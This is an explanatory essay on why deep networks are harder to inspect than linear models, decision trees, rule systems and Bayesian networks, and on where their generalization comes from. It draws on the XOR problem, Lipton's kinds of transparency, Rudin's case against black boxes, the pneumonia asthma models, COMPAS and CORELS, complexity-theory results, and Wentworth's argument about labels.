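# Why deep networks are harder to inspect than other models, and where their power to generalize comes from

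## What it means to inspect a learned model

Machine learning makes a computer program by fitting it to examples, instead of having a programmer write out its rules. A deep network is one kind of program made this way. It passes its input through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and the fitting sets the weights. Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are inherently harder for people to inspect than older kinds of model, or harder only because engineers build them so large and set them such hard tasks. They also disagree about whether data and size alone explain why deep networks do well on inputs that were not in their training data, or whether the networks' layout, the way engineers train them, or some match with the structure of real tasks also contributes.

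Both arguments lean on a few terms, and nearly all of them show up in a problem small enough to check by hand.

### One light and two switches

A staircase light can have one switch at the bottom and another at the top. We write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for a switch that is down. The light is on (1) when exactly one switch is up, and off (0) otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or".

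A model of the light is a formula or procedure with some numbers still to be set. Those numbers are its *parameters*, or weights. *Training* adjusts them until the model's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The *optimizer* is the procedure that makes these adjustments. For deep networks it is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats. A *model class* is the set of all functions that one kind of model can express, across all possible values of its parameters.

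The obvious thing to try first is a linear model, f(x1, x2) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2, with the light on whenever f is above zero. It has three parameters, and no setting of them works. Add up the outputs for opposite corners:

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = 2b + w1 + w2 = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

The two sums are equal for every choice of weights, but XOR needs both terms on the left to be zero or less and both terms on the right to be more than zero, so no choice of weights works. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the same result geometrically. If the four inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two "on" corners from the two "off" corners. The book credits the proof to Minsky and Papert (1969). *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville) shows that minimizing the squared error sets both weights to zero and b to one half, so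 the model outputs one half for every input. The linear model fails because flipping the top switch should turn the light on or off depending on the bottom switch, while the formula has a single fixed coefficient for the top switch.

(XOR is unusual in this. Two yes/no inputs allow sixteen different functions, and by the count in *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course book, only XOR and its opposite are out of a linear model's reach.)

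A decision tree, which tests one condition at a time and branches on the result, handles the two switches easily. It first tests whether the bottom switch is up. If that switch is down, the light is on when the top switch is up. If it is up, the light is on when the top switch is down. Every input takes two tests and ends at one of four endpoints, called leaves.

A small network can do it too. It needs one nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The two networks below each have two of these units in the middle and a weighted sum at the end.

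| x1, x2 | ReLU(x1−x2) + ReLU(x2−x1) | ReLU(x1+x2) − 2·ReLU(x1+x2−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

Both networks are right on all four inputs, but they compute the answer differently. The network in the middle column *compares* the switches, with each unit measuring how far one switch is above the other. The network in the right-hand column, which is the one in both textbooks, *counts* them. One unit gives the number of switches that are up, the other gives the number beyond the first, and the output is the first value minus twice the second. The comparing network produces the same intermediate values, (0,0), for both inputs where the light is off. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the counting network instead merges the two inputs where the light is on, producing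 (1,0) for both.

Infinitely many other sets of weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying every weight inside a ReLU by ten and dividing the weight outside it by ten leaves the output unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that gradient descent would usually not find whole numbers like these, and that the weights it finds depend on the values it started from. So even with two inputs, someone has to do the arithmetic to learn what function a list of trained weights computes.

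### The input that nobody showed it

Now suppose that training uses only three of the four cases, leaving out the one where both switches are up. Two of the sixteen possible functions, XOR and OR, fit those three examples equally well. OR would be the right function for a doorbell with two buttons.

The linear model still makes a prediction for (1,1). Rearranging the equation above gives f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(0,0), which must be above zero if the model is right on the three examples. Every linear model that fits the examples therefore predicts "on", which is correct for doorbells but wrong for staircases. We can work this out before training the model.

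If we replace the 2 in the counting network with an adjustable weight v, the output becomes ReLU(x1+x2) − v·ReLU(x1+x2−1). The network computes XOR when v = 2 and OR when v = 1. The unit that v multiplies outputs zero on all three training examples, so v doesn't affect the error. If the other weights already have the values shown, gradient descent leaves v at its initial value.

*Generalization* is accuracy on examples not used in training, and *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. A survey by Gordon and desJardins quotes Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term is not a criticism here, because a learner needs some bias to generalize. In *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture, Isola (2024) gives the example of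 a learner that stores every training example in a filing cabinet and looks it up on demand. This learner makes no errors on the stored examples but has no answer for new ones.

With more inputs, bias has to decide much more. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings. If a learner is shown the output for 1,000 of them, 2^24 functions (nearly 17 million) still fit the data, because each of the 24 remaining settings could give "on" or "off". For any one of those settings, exactly half of these functions give "on", so the learner needs some preference among them to make a prediction. No preference is best for every conceivable task (the "No Free Lunch" argument).

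The two XOR networks agree on every input the original problem allowed, but they can give opposite answers on other inputs. If the switches are replaced with sliders and both are set to one half, the comparing network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

### What a person can read off

We call a model *inspectable* if a person can work out and check its behavior by examining the model itself. How far this is possible depends a good deal on the kind of model.

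Inspecting a linear model reveals a lot about how it behaves, for reasons Räz (2024) lists in *ML interpretability*. The function is a flat surface over the inputs, and each weight shows how strongly its input counts. The contributions add, so no input alters the effect of another. The same change in an input also produces the same change in the output everywhere, so understanding the model in one spot means understanding it everywhere. If a made-up credit score is 20 plus half a point per year in a job minus 3 points per missed payment, then a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 3 points, and six years in the job offset it.

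A decision tree lacks that uniformity. It divides the input space into boxes and gives each box one output, so a person can read it by following a path of questions down to a leaf, and that path is a complete account of the prediction. Räz thinks the two ways of understanding a model differ so much that they are separate paradigms of interpretability, which is a reason to be wary of placing models on a single scale from "clear" to "opaque".

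Hand-written rule systems involve no training. The medical program MYCIN had about 450 rules, of roughly this form: if the patient has a primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) for bacteroides. A doctor can read that rule and object to it. MYCIN's builders also made it able to explain its actions because, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, experts are more likely to accept a program that can. But a readable rule may not include its justification. Clancey observes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that justifying them requires knowledge that the rules leave out. Whoever chose the 0.7 presumably had a reason, but the rule doesn't record it.

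A Bayesian network's diagram shows its assumptions. Each variable is a node, an arrow marks a direct dependence, and every node has a table of probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Suppose that 10% of patients have flu, that 90% of those with flu have a fever, and that 20% of the others do too. The chance of flu given fever is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third, and every number in the calculation has a plain meaning. If we add a node for cough, with an arrow from flu but none between cough and fever, we assume that once you know whether the patient has flu, fever gives no further information about cough. A doctor can dispute that assumption without doing any arithmetic. Size also makes these networks harder to inspect, because a yes/no node with twenty yes/no nodes pointing to it needs a table of more than a million rows.

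Anyone who has a deep network's file can see every weight and repeat every multiplication without knowing what the individual parts mean. In a linear model, you can read how the output behaves directly from a weight, but in a deep network, as Räz notes, the relation between parameters and output is not straightforward, because each weight's effect depends on the weights in the layers before and after it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the other layers should do, which is why those layers are called hidden. The XOR networks had two hidden units each, and it was easy to say what each unit did. A layer of 1,000 units feeding another 1,000 has a million weights between them, and a network may also represent several features of its input with overlapping sets of units (superposition), so even one unit may not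 have a single meaning.

### Three senses of "transparent"

People who call linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable usually don't define the term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divided model transparency into three properties, and most later writers have kept its labels.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. Whether a model meets this standard depends mainly on its size rather than its type. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be *less* transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million leaves, yet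 any one prediction takes only twenty questions, so a person can check a single decision without seeing the whole tree. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, which may each be simple but too numerous for a person to work through by thought alone.

*Decomposability* means that each part of the model, including its inputs, has an intuitive meaning. Linear models seem to qualify if their inputs are meaningful, but Lipton adds that their weights can be fragile. In his example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz accepts this but argues that it is irrelevant to inspection, because fragile weights are a problem for someone who wants to learn about flu from the model and don't make the function it computes any harder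 to read. That seems right, though it does little to help a reader who takes the sign of the weight for a medical finding.

Lipton's *algorithmic transparency* concerns the training process rather than the trained model. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. Their optimizers clearly work, but researchers could not explain why or guarantee that they would work on the next problem.

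The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has since changed. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the term for understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open. Taken literally, the second definition would include any network whose weights are public. The change matters because *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't hold under Lipton's original meaning, because anyone can simulate the counting network by hand, but that doesn't guarantee where gradient descent will end up when it trains a network of that shape.

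Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs, which make them less decomposable. The deep network works from raw inputs that people recognize.

### An explanation is a second object

Another way to make sense of a model is to leave it as it is and add an explanation afterwards, called a *post hoc* explanation. This may be a sentence in English, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. It may also be a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one near a particular input.

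Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, insists on distinguishing post hoc explanation from inspecting a model. She calls a model a black box if its function is secret or too complicated for any human to comprehend, and puts deep networks in the "too complicated" group. She calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the domain. Such a model supplies its own explanation. A post hoc explanation is usually a separate model, and she argues that it cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

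The staircase light shows how this happens. When the bottom switch is down and the top switch is up, "because the top switch is up" is a good local explanation of why the light is on. The same explanation is backwards when the bottom switch is up, because then the light is on only if the top switch is down.

Even a summary that matches a model's outputs exactly may not describe how the model computes them. The two-question decision tree matches both XOR networks on all four inputs, but it describes neither, since one compares, the other counts, and neither tests the inputs one after another. Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, a hypothetical model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race might reproduce the model's predictions well, but it would then imply that the model flagged a defendant for being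 black, when race was never among the model's inputs.

Whether that counts against the imitation depends on what it is for. Räz separates understanding the function that a model computes from understanding its inner workings, and an exact copy would be enough for understanding the function. The halfway sliders show why the workings matter too: two models that match on every case anyone has checked can differ on the next one, because they work differently inside. The distinction between the two approaches is also less sharp than Rudin's argument suggests. Lipton says it is not absolute, since some methods that people apply after training try to find out what the parameters do. For example, a researcher who looks inside a trained network for the part that counts switches is working after training, but is studying the model itself rather than an imitation.

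### Where the two arguments meet

A simple model's formula shows both what the model does and the assumptions built into it. Anyone who sees b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 can see that neither input can change the effect of the other, and can work out the model's prediction for the missing staircase case with one line of algebra. The missing arrows in a Bayesian network also show its assumptions.

Even in simple models, some bias comes from the learning procedure. Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, roughly what a learner can express, from procedural bias, roughly how it searches, and decision trees have plenty of the second. The usual procedure for growing a tree picks, at each step, the question that most reduces the error. On XOR, neither first question reduces the error, because each leaves both groups half on and half off. A procedure that stops when no question helps will therefore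 never find the two-question tree. Still, this preference can be stated in a sentence and read directly from the procedure.

A deep network's formula rules out very little. Jurafsky and Martin remark that even a network with a single hidden layer can learn any function, so knowing that a model is a network is not enough to predict whether it will treat the missing case as a staircase or a doorbell. In the example above, that depended on the starting value of v. In a real network, it could depend on the starting weights, the optimizer, the layout of the layers, or all of these at once, and no engineer wrote the preference down. Isola reasons that since deep networks do generalize, and fitting the training data cannot explain why (the filing cabinet fits the data too), they must have helpful inductive biases, which researchers do not yet fully know how to characterize. The only way to learn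 what those biases are is to study the networks and their training, but the networks' weights are hard to read.

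## The case that deep networks are harder to inspect than simpler models

People who hold this view are usually thinking of decisions that someone must be able to justify, such as refusing a loan or sending a patient home. They think a person can check the grounds for such a decision by reading a decision tree or a short list of weights, but not by reading a deep network.

### The mortgage lawsuit

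Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the model has no access to applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the model accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

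If the model is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens, or even how. A decision tree or a Bayesian network is much more transparent. An auditor who reads one might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in very poor areas or used to live there. In a tree, the address would appear as a question at some branch, and the auditor could see which applicants reach that branch and what happens to them afterwards. In a network, the address would feed into many hidden units, each of which also mixes in the applicant's income, debts and everything else. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the English labels on a tree or Bayesian network do much of the work here.)

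This thought experiment compares a *complicated* network with a tree whose size Bostrom and Yudkowsky never mention, so it can't show whether the trouble comes from using a network or from using a complicated model. An auditor could also learn something about the network without reading it, by resubmitting the same applications with different addresses, but would first have to suspect the addresses. Someone reading a tree can find a problem that nobody thought to test for, and this advantage mattered in a real medical project.

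### The pneumonia models

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. They trained eight models on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The records came from 78 hospitals and gave 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

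For each model, the researchers took the patients it predicted were most likely to survive, from the top 10% up to the top 60%, and counted how many had died. At every cutoff, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. For the top 30%, every model's error rate was below 1.5%. The differences were so small that Cooper and colleagues estimated they would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show that another model differed from logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability.

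Their neural network had only eight hidden units and about 600 weights, which is tiny by present standards, but they wrote that it was difficult to inspect such a network for what it had learned, or to modify it to include medical knowledge missing from the data. The rule-based models in the study were not much smaller, averaging 204 rules with 475 conditions in total. If those models were easier to read, size can't have been the main reason. A doctor can judge a rule such as "if systolic blood pressure is 60 or less, predict death" without looking at the others. Working out a prediction may still require adding up the strengths of several conflicting rules.

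*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule from this project that became famous. A rule-based system trained on one of the pneumonia datasets learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because the model predicted a low risk would have denied them the care that lowered it.

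More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as a good sign. Cooper and colleagues' database covered only people treated in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had stated this assumption, but it fails for patients with asthma.

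Caruana and colleagues report that logistic regression also learned that asthma lowers risk, and are certain that the neural networks did too. With logistic regression, the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They also knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers risk.

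Fixing every problem the researchers found in the rules might not have made the more accurate network ready to use, because it may have learned patterns that the rules missed. This seems to have happened. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the old rule-based system had not learned. The researchers now believe that the 1990s network had learned them, but they had no way of knowing at the time.

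They found the new patterns with an additive model, which Caruana and colleagues trained on the same 14,199 patients. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. A linear model is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines and there are no pairs. One pair term would be enough to represent the staircase light. The model for pneumonia has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and a reader can add up their contributions for a patient. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death, and a very high fever adds about one point, which raises the chance to about 23%. A doctor can repair the model by deleting or redrawing the asthma term.

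The curves also revealed a quirk in the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and when the researchers looked into it, they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

Caruana and colleagues compared accuracy using the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also trained the models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, where the AUC compares patients who returned with those who didn't.

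| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one at a time) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison doesn't include a new neural network. Caruana and colleagues say only that the earlier networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them at roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

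Choosing a readable model sometimes meant giving up more accuracy. On another of the project's datasets, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Prediction errors harm patients too. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) compared eleven models on a smaller group of patients (1,601 for training and 686 for testing), and a specialized neural network predicted best. They concluded that for a common and costly disease, even small improvements in prediction are likely to improve care significantly, so finding the most accurate model possible is important.

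The models also became harder to read as they grew. The return-to-hospital data had 3,956 inputs, and the additive model had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a patient's risk and showed only the top six for three patients. They say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Sorting the terms this way helps a doctor check one prediction, but a dangerous pattern that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed among the other terms.

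### A short list of rules for predicting arrest

Courts in the United States use a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with the following rules, which a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

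1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, Rudin reports, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't. (Similar doesn't mean good, since two models can be wrong equally often.)

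CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems that eliminate large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute. Because CORELS finds the best list, a failed search can't be the reason for poor results. Older methods add one condition at a time, like the tree-growing procedure that fails on XOR. Rudin points out that when such a method gives poor results, it is hard to tell whether the search failed or no simple model would have worked.

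Anyone can criticize the list after reading it once. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offenses. It also predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offenses, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. A defendant's lawyer could raise either point in court.

Even basic facts about COMPAS are hard to establish. Rudin notes that the score ignores how serious the current crime is and that judges are supposed to account for this themselves, though many may not know it. ProPublica's journalists relied on a linear imitation of COMPAS when they accused it of depending on race. Rudin thinks the imitation may have used race when the original did not, as in her rearrest example. Clerical errors are another problem. If people enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

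None of this is much evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS isn't one. According to Rudin, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. It is a black box only because it is secret. The comparison is good evidence that a court gains no accuracy from the secret formula, but it doesn't show that a three-rule list can match a network trained on the same records.

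### Why accuracy need not suffer

Many people who think neural networks are hard to interpret also think we have to accept this to get their accuracy. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, described how capability and transparency are often in tension. It quoted a passage describing neural networks as accurate but hard to interpret, and rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but limited in accuracy.

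Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is *necessary*. A well-known chart from an American defense research agency shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but she points out that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age and number of prior offenses. She says that once such data is properly prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often show no significant difference in performance from much simpler models.

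Some of her evidence comes from her own work. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair notes and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, correcting those errors and retraining. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit default, the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models performed as well as black boxes, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

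Rudin's explanation for such results relies on what she calls the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the set is

{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

for some small tolerance ε. A limited amount of data often can't distinguish between many different models, so this set may be large. If it is large and its members make varied predictions, she argues, some of them can probably be approximated well by simpler functions, and then the set probably includes a simple model too. She treats the fact that very different algorithms often perform alike on the same data as a sign that large Rashomon sets are common.

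The pneumonia study produced eight kinds of model with almost the same error rates, one of which used only nine variables and ten parameters.

A large set of accurate models doesn't necessarily include a simple one, though. In the example with ten switches, nearly 17 million functions fit the 1,000 known settings perfectly. If coin tosses had produced those 1,000 outputs, no short rule list would come close to any of these functions, which vary little because they all agree on 1,000 of the 1,024 settings. The argument works best when the outcome depends partly on things that the data doesn't record, as arrests and deaths do. Even the best model then makes many mistakes, and quite different models can do about as well. Rudin argues that this is a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist often, but admits that they may be hard to find.

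She therefore argues that sellers should have to justify using a black box. She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task. She writes that she has looked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box.

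Images are harder for her because a single pixel means very little, so a rule about a few pixels would be useless. Her group built a network with an added layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But the similarity measure is itself learned, so a person can see that the network matched two throats without knowing which features made them match.

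Nobody has built a rule list, scoring system or additive model that can translate, summarize and answer questions as well as a large language model. Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead therefore can't be applied to these tasks, and anyone who wants to inspect a large language model has to study the network itself.

### Measuring the difference

These cases show people reading one model and failing to read another, but they don't measure how much harder the second is to read. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this by comparing how much computation it can take to answer the same question about different kinds of model. By their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another with respect to a question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first.

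They studied models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and asked four questions about them:

- *Minimum change*: can we reverse the output by changing at most k inputs?
- *Checking a sufficient reason*: does a given subset of the input values fix the output, whatever the remaining values are?
- *Smallest sufficient reason*: is there a sufficient reason with at most k values?
- *Counting completions*: if we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"?

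A small made-up tree for pneumonia patients shows what these mean. It has five leaves:

- 65 or under, not confused: home
- 65 or under, confused: hospital
- over 65, low blood pressure: hospital
- over 65, normal blood pressure, confused: hospital
- over 65, normal blood pressure, not confused: home

Take a patient who is over 65, has normal blood pressure and is confused. The tree sends her to hospital after three questions, but her confusion alone is sufficient for that decision. To check this, we cross out the leaves that require a patient who is not confused. The three remaining leaves are all labelled "hospital", so her age and blood pressure make no difference. Her age and blood pressure are not sufficient without the confusion, because one of the leaves that fit them is labelled "home". The smallest sufficient reason therefore has one value, although the path has three. The tree also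 shows that changing only her confusion would send her home, and that one of the four possible patients who are not confused goes to hospital.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how the cost of each question grows with the size of the model:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models with a cutoff | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
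| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial time* means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In an *NP* problem, a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in a *coNP* problem, a "no" answer does. For example, a single completion with a different output refutes a proposed sufficient reason. The *complete* problems are the hardest in their class, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve them. *#P* contains the counting versions of NP problems.

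Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a tree because we only have to cross out branches, as above. It is easy for a linear model because we can set each free input to the value that most favors a different output and see whether the output changes. In a network, a unit may push the output up for one combination of inputs and down for another, so there is no single worst case to try.

The proof that checking sufficient reasons is hard for ReLU networks uses ReLU units to compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". We can therefore turn any logical formula into a network of about the same size. Suppose the network outputs "no" for some input. The empty subset is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the network outputs "no" for *every* input, which means the formula can never be true. A fast method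 for checking sufficient reasons in all ReLU networks would also let us check whether a given formula can never be true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because there are so many subsets of the inputs to consider, about 10¹⁵ for a case with 50 inputs. We can check each subset quickly in a tree, but checking even one in a network is coNP-complete. This moves the network's search problem up to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP. A linear model avoids the search, because we can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the output and add them in that order until they guarantee it.

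Barceló and colleagues also found that the minimum-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a further unproven assumption about complexity holds and the precision of the weights is limited.

### Where the formal gap closes

These worst-case results show that questions are hard to answer about *some* networks, such as those that encode difficult formulas, but gradient descent may never produce such networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people can understand. A decision tree can be too big for anyone to read even though a computer can quickly check a sufficient reason in it.

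The comparison also measures each model against its own size, which favors trees. Suppose a staircase has twenty switches and the light is on when an odd number of them are up. A tree for this light has to test every switch on every path, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves, or more than a million. A network can do the same job with twenty hidden units. Even if inspecting a tree takes time polynomial in its size, it can be slow when the tree is this large.

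The ranking also depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models than for trees, but counting is harder. Counting is in the same complexity class for linear models as for networks. However, Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

Linear models can also be as hard to analyze as networks when the question is about a model's behavior as a whole. Suppose that a scoring system gives 14, 23, 31 and 47 points for four conditions and 1 point for a fifth, and flags anyone who scores 71 or more. The fifth condition matters only if some of the other four add up to exactly 70, as 23 and 47 do. With a hundred conditions and very large point values, deciding whether a condition ever matters becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The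 same decision is also NP-complete for a ReLU network, but takes polynomial time for a tree. Linear scores stay manageable in practice because their points are usually small whole numbers, so there are few possible totals. Rudin's group, for instance, limits the points in its scoring systems to whole numbers from −10 to 10.

A combination of readable models can also be hard to check. The condition "a or b or not c" is a linear model with a cutoff, since it holds exactly when a + b + (1 − c) is at least 1. Many hard logical problems consist of a list of such conditions that must all hold at once. If there are m conditions, we can build a committee with one linear model for each condition and m − 1 members that always vote "no". A majority votes "yes" only when every condition holds. Checking a sufficient reason for the committee's decision is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for a ReLU network,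 even though each member is easy to read.

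## The case that task and size, not deep learning, make a model unreadable

Both sides of this dispute agree that a person cannot work out a large language model's behavior by reading its weights, but they disagree about why. Several writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think that any model able to do the same job would be about as hard to read. They think the usual examples of readable models are readable because they are small and because somebody named their parts.

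### A diagram without its labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a diagram like those in Judea Pearl's work on causality. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram has five nodes and five arrows and is easy to follow.

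The computer doesn't use the words, though. The same diagram and code could model someone's sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well the person sleeps, and sleep affects how much work they get done the next day. If we replace the five names with random strings, every probability the model computes stays the same, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. The probabilities in the earlier flu example would fit rain and traffic jams just as well as flu and fever.

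Wentworth accepts that the comparison could seem unfair, since nobody builds such a diagram to find out what its nodes refer to, but he thinks interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. When researchers search a deep network for a unit that responds only to trees, they are trying to learn what the unit stands for. The equivalent job for a probabilistic model is to work out what each node stands for from the rest of the model, without using the names. He says we are no better at this than at reading networks. A programmer can write "tree" next to a node, but somebody still has to check that the node tracks trees. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand a unit that has no name.

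The heart-rate column in the pneumonia records had a misleading name of this sort, since a zero didn't mean a heart rate of zero. But the researchers learned this from a readable model, so the example supports both sides of the argument.

The argument about labels works best against models whose nodes stand for things that aren't in the data. A decision tree has no such nodes, because each of its questions refers to a column of the table, as do the curves in an additive model. People named those columns, but a network trained on the same table gets the same names and still has hidden units that nobody named. So labels can't fully explain the difference in cases like the mortgage and pneumonia models. But when the inputs are pixels or words, any useful model needs intermediate concepts, such as an edge, a beak or a sarcastic tone, and someone has to find out which parts of the model stand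 for them.

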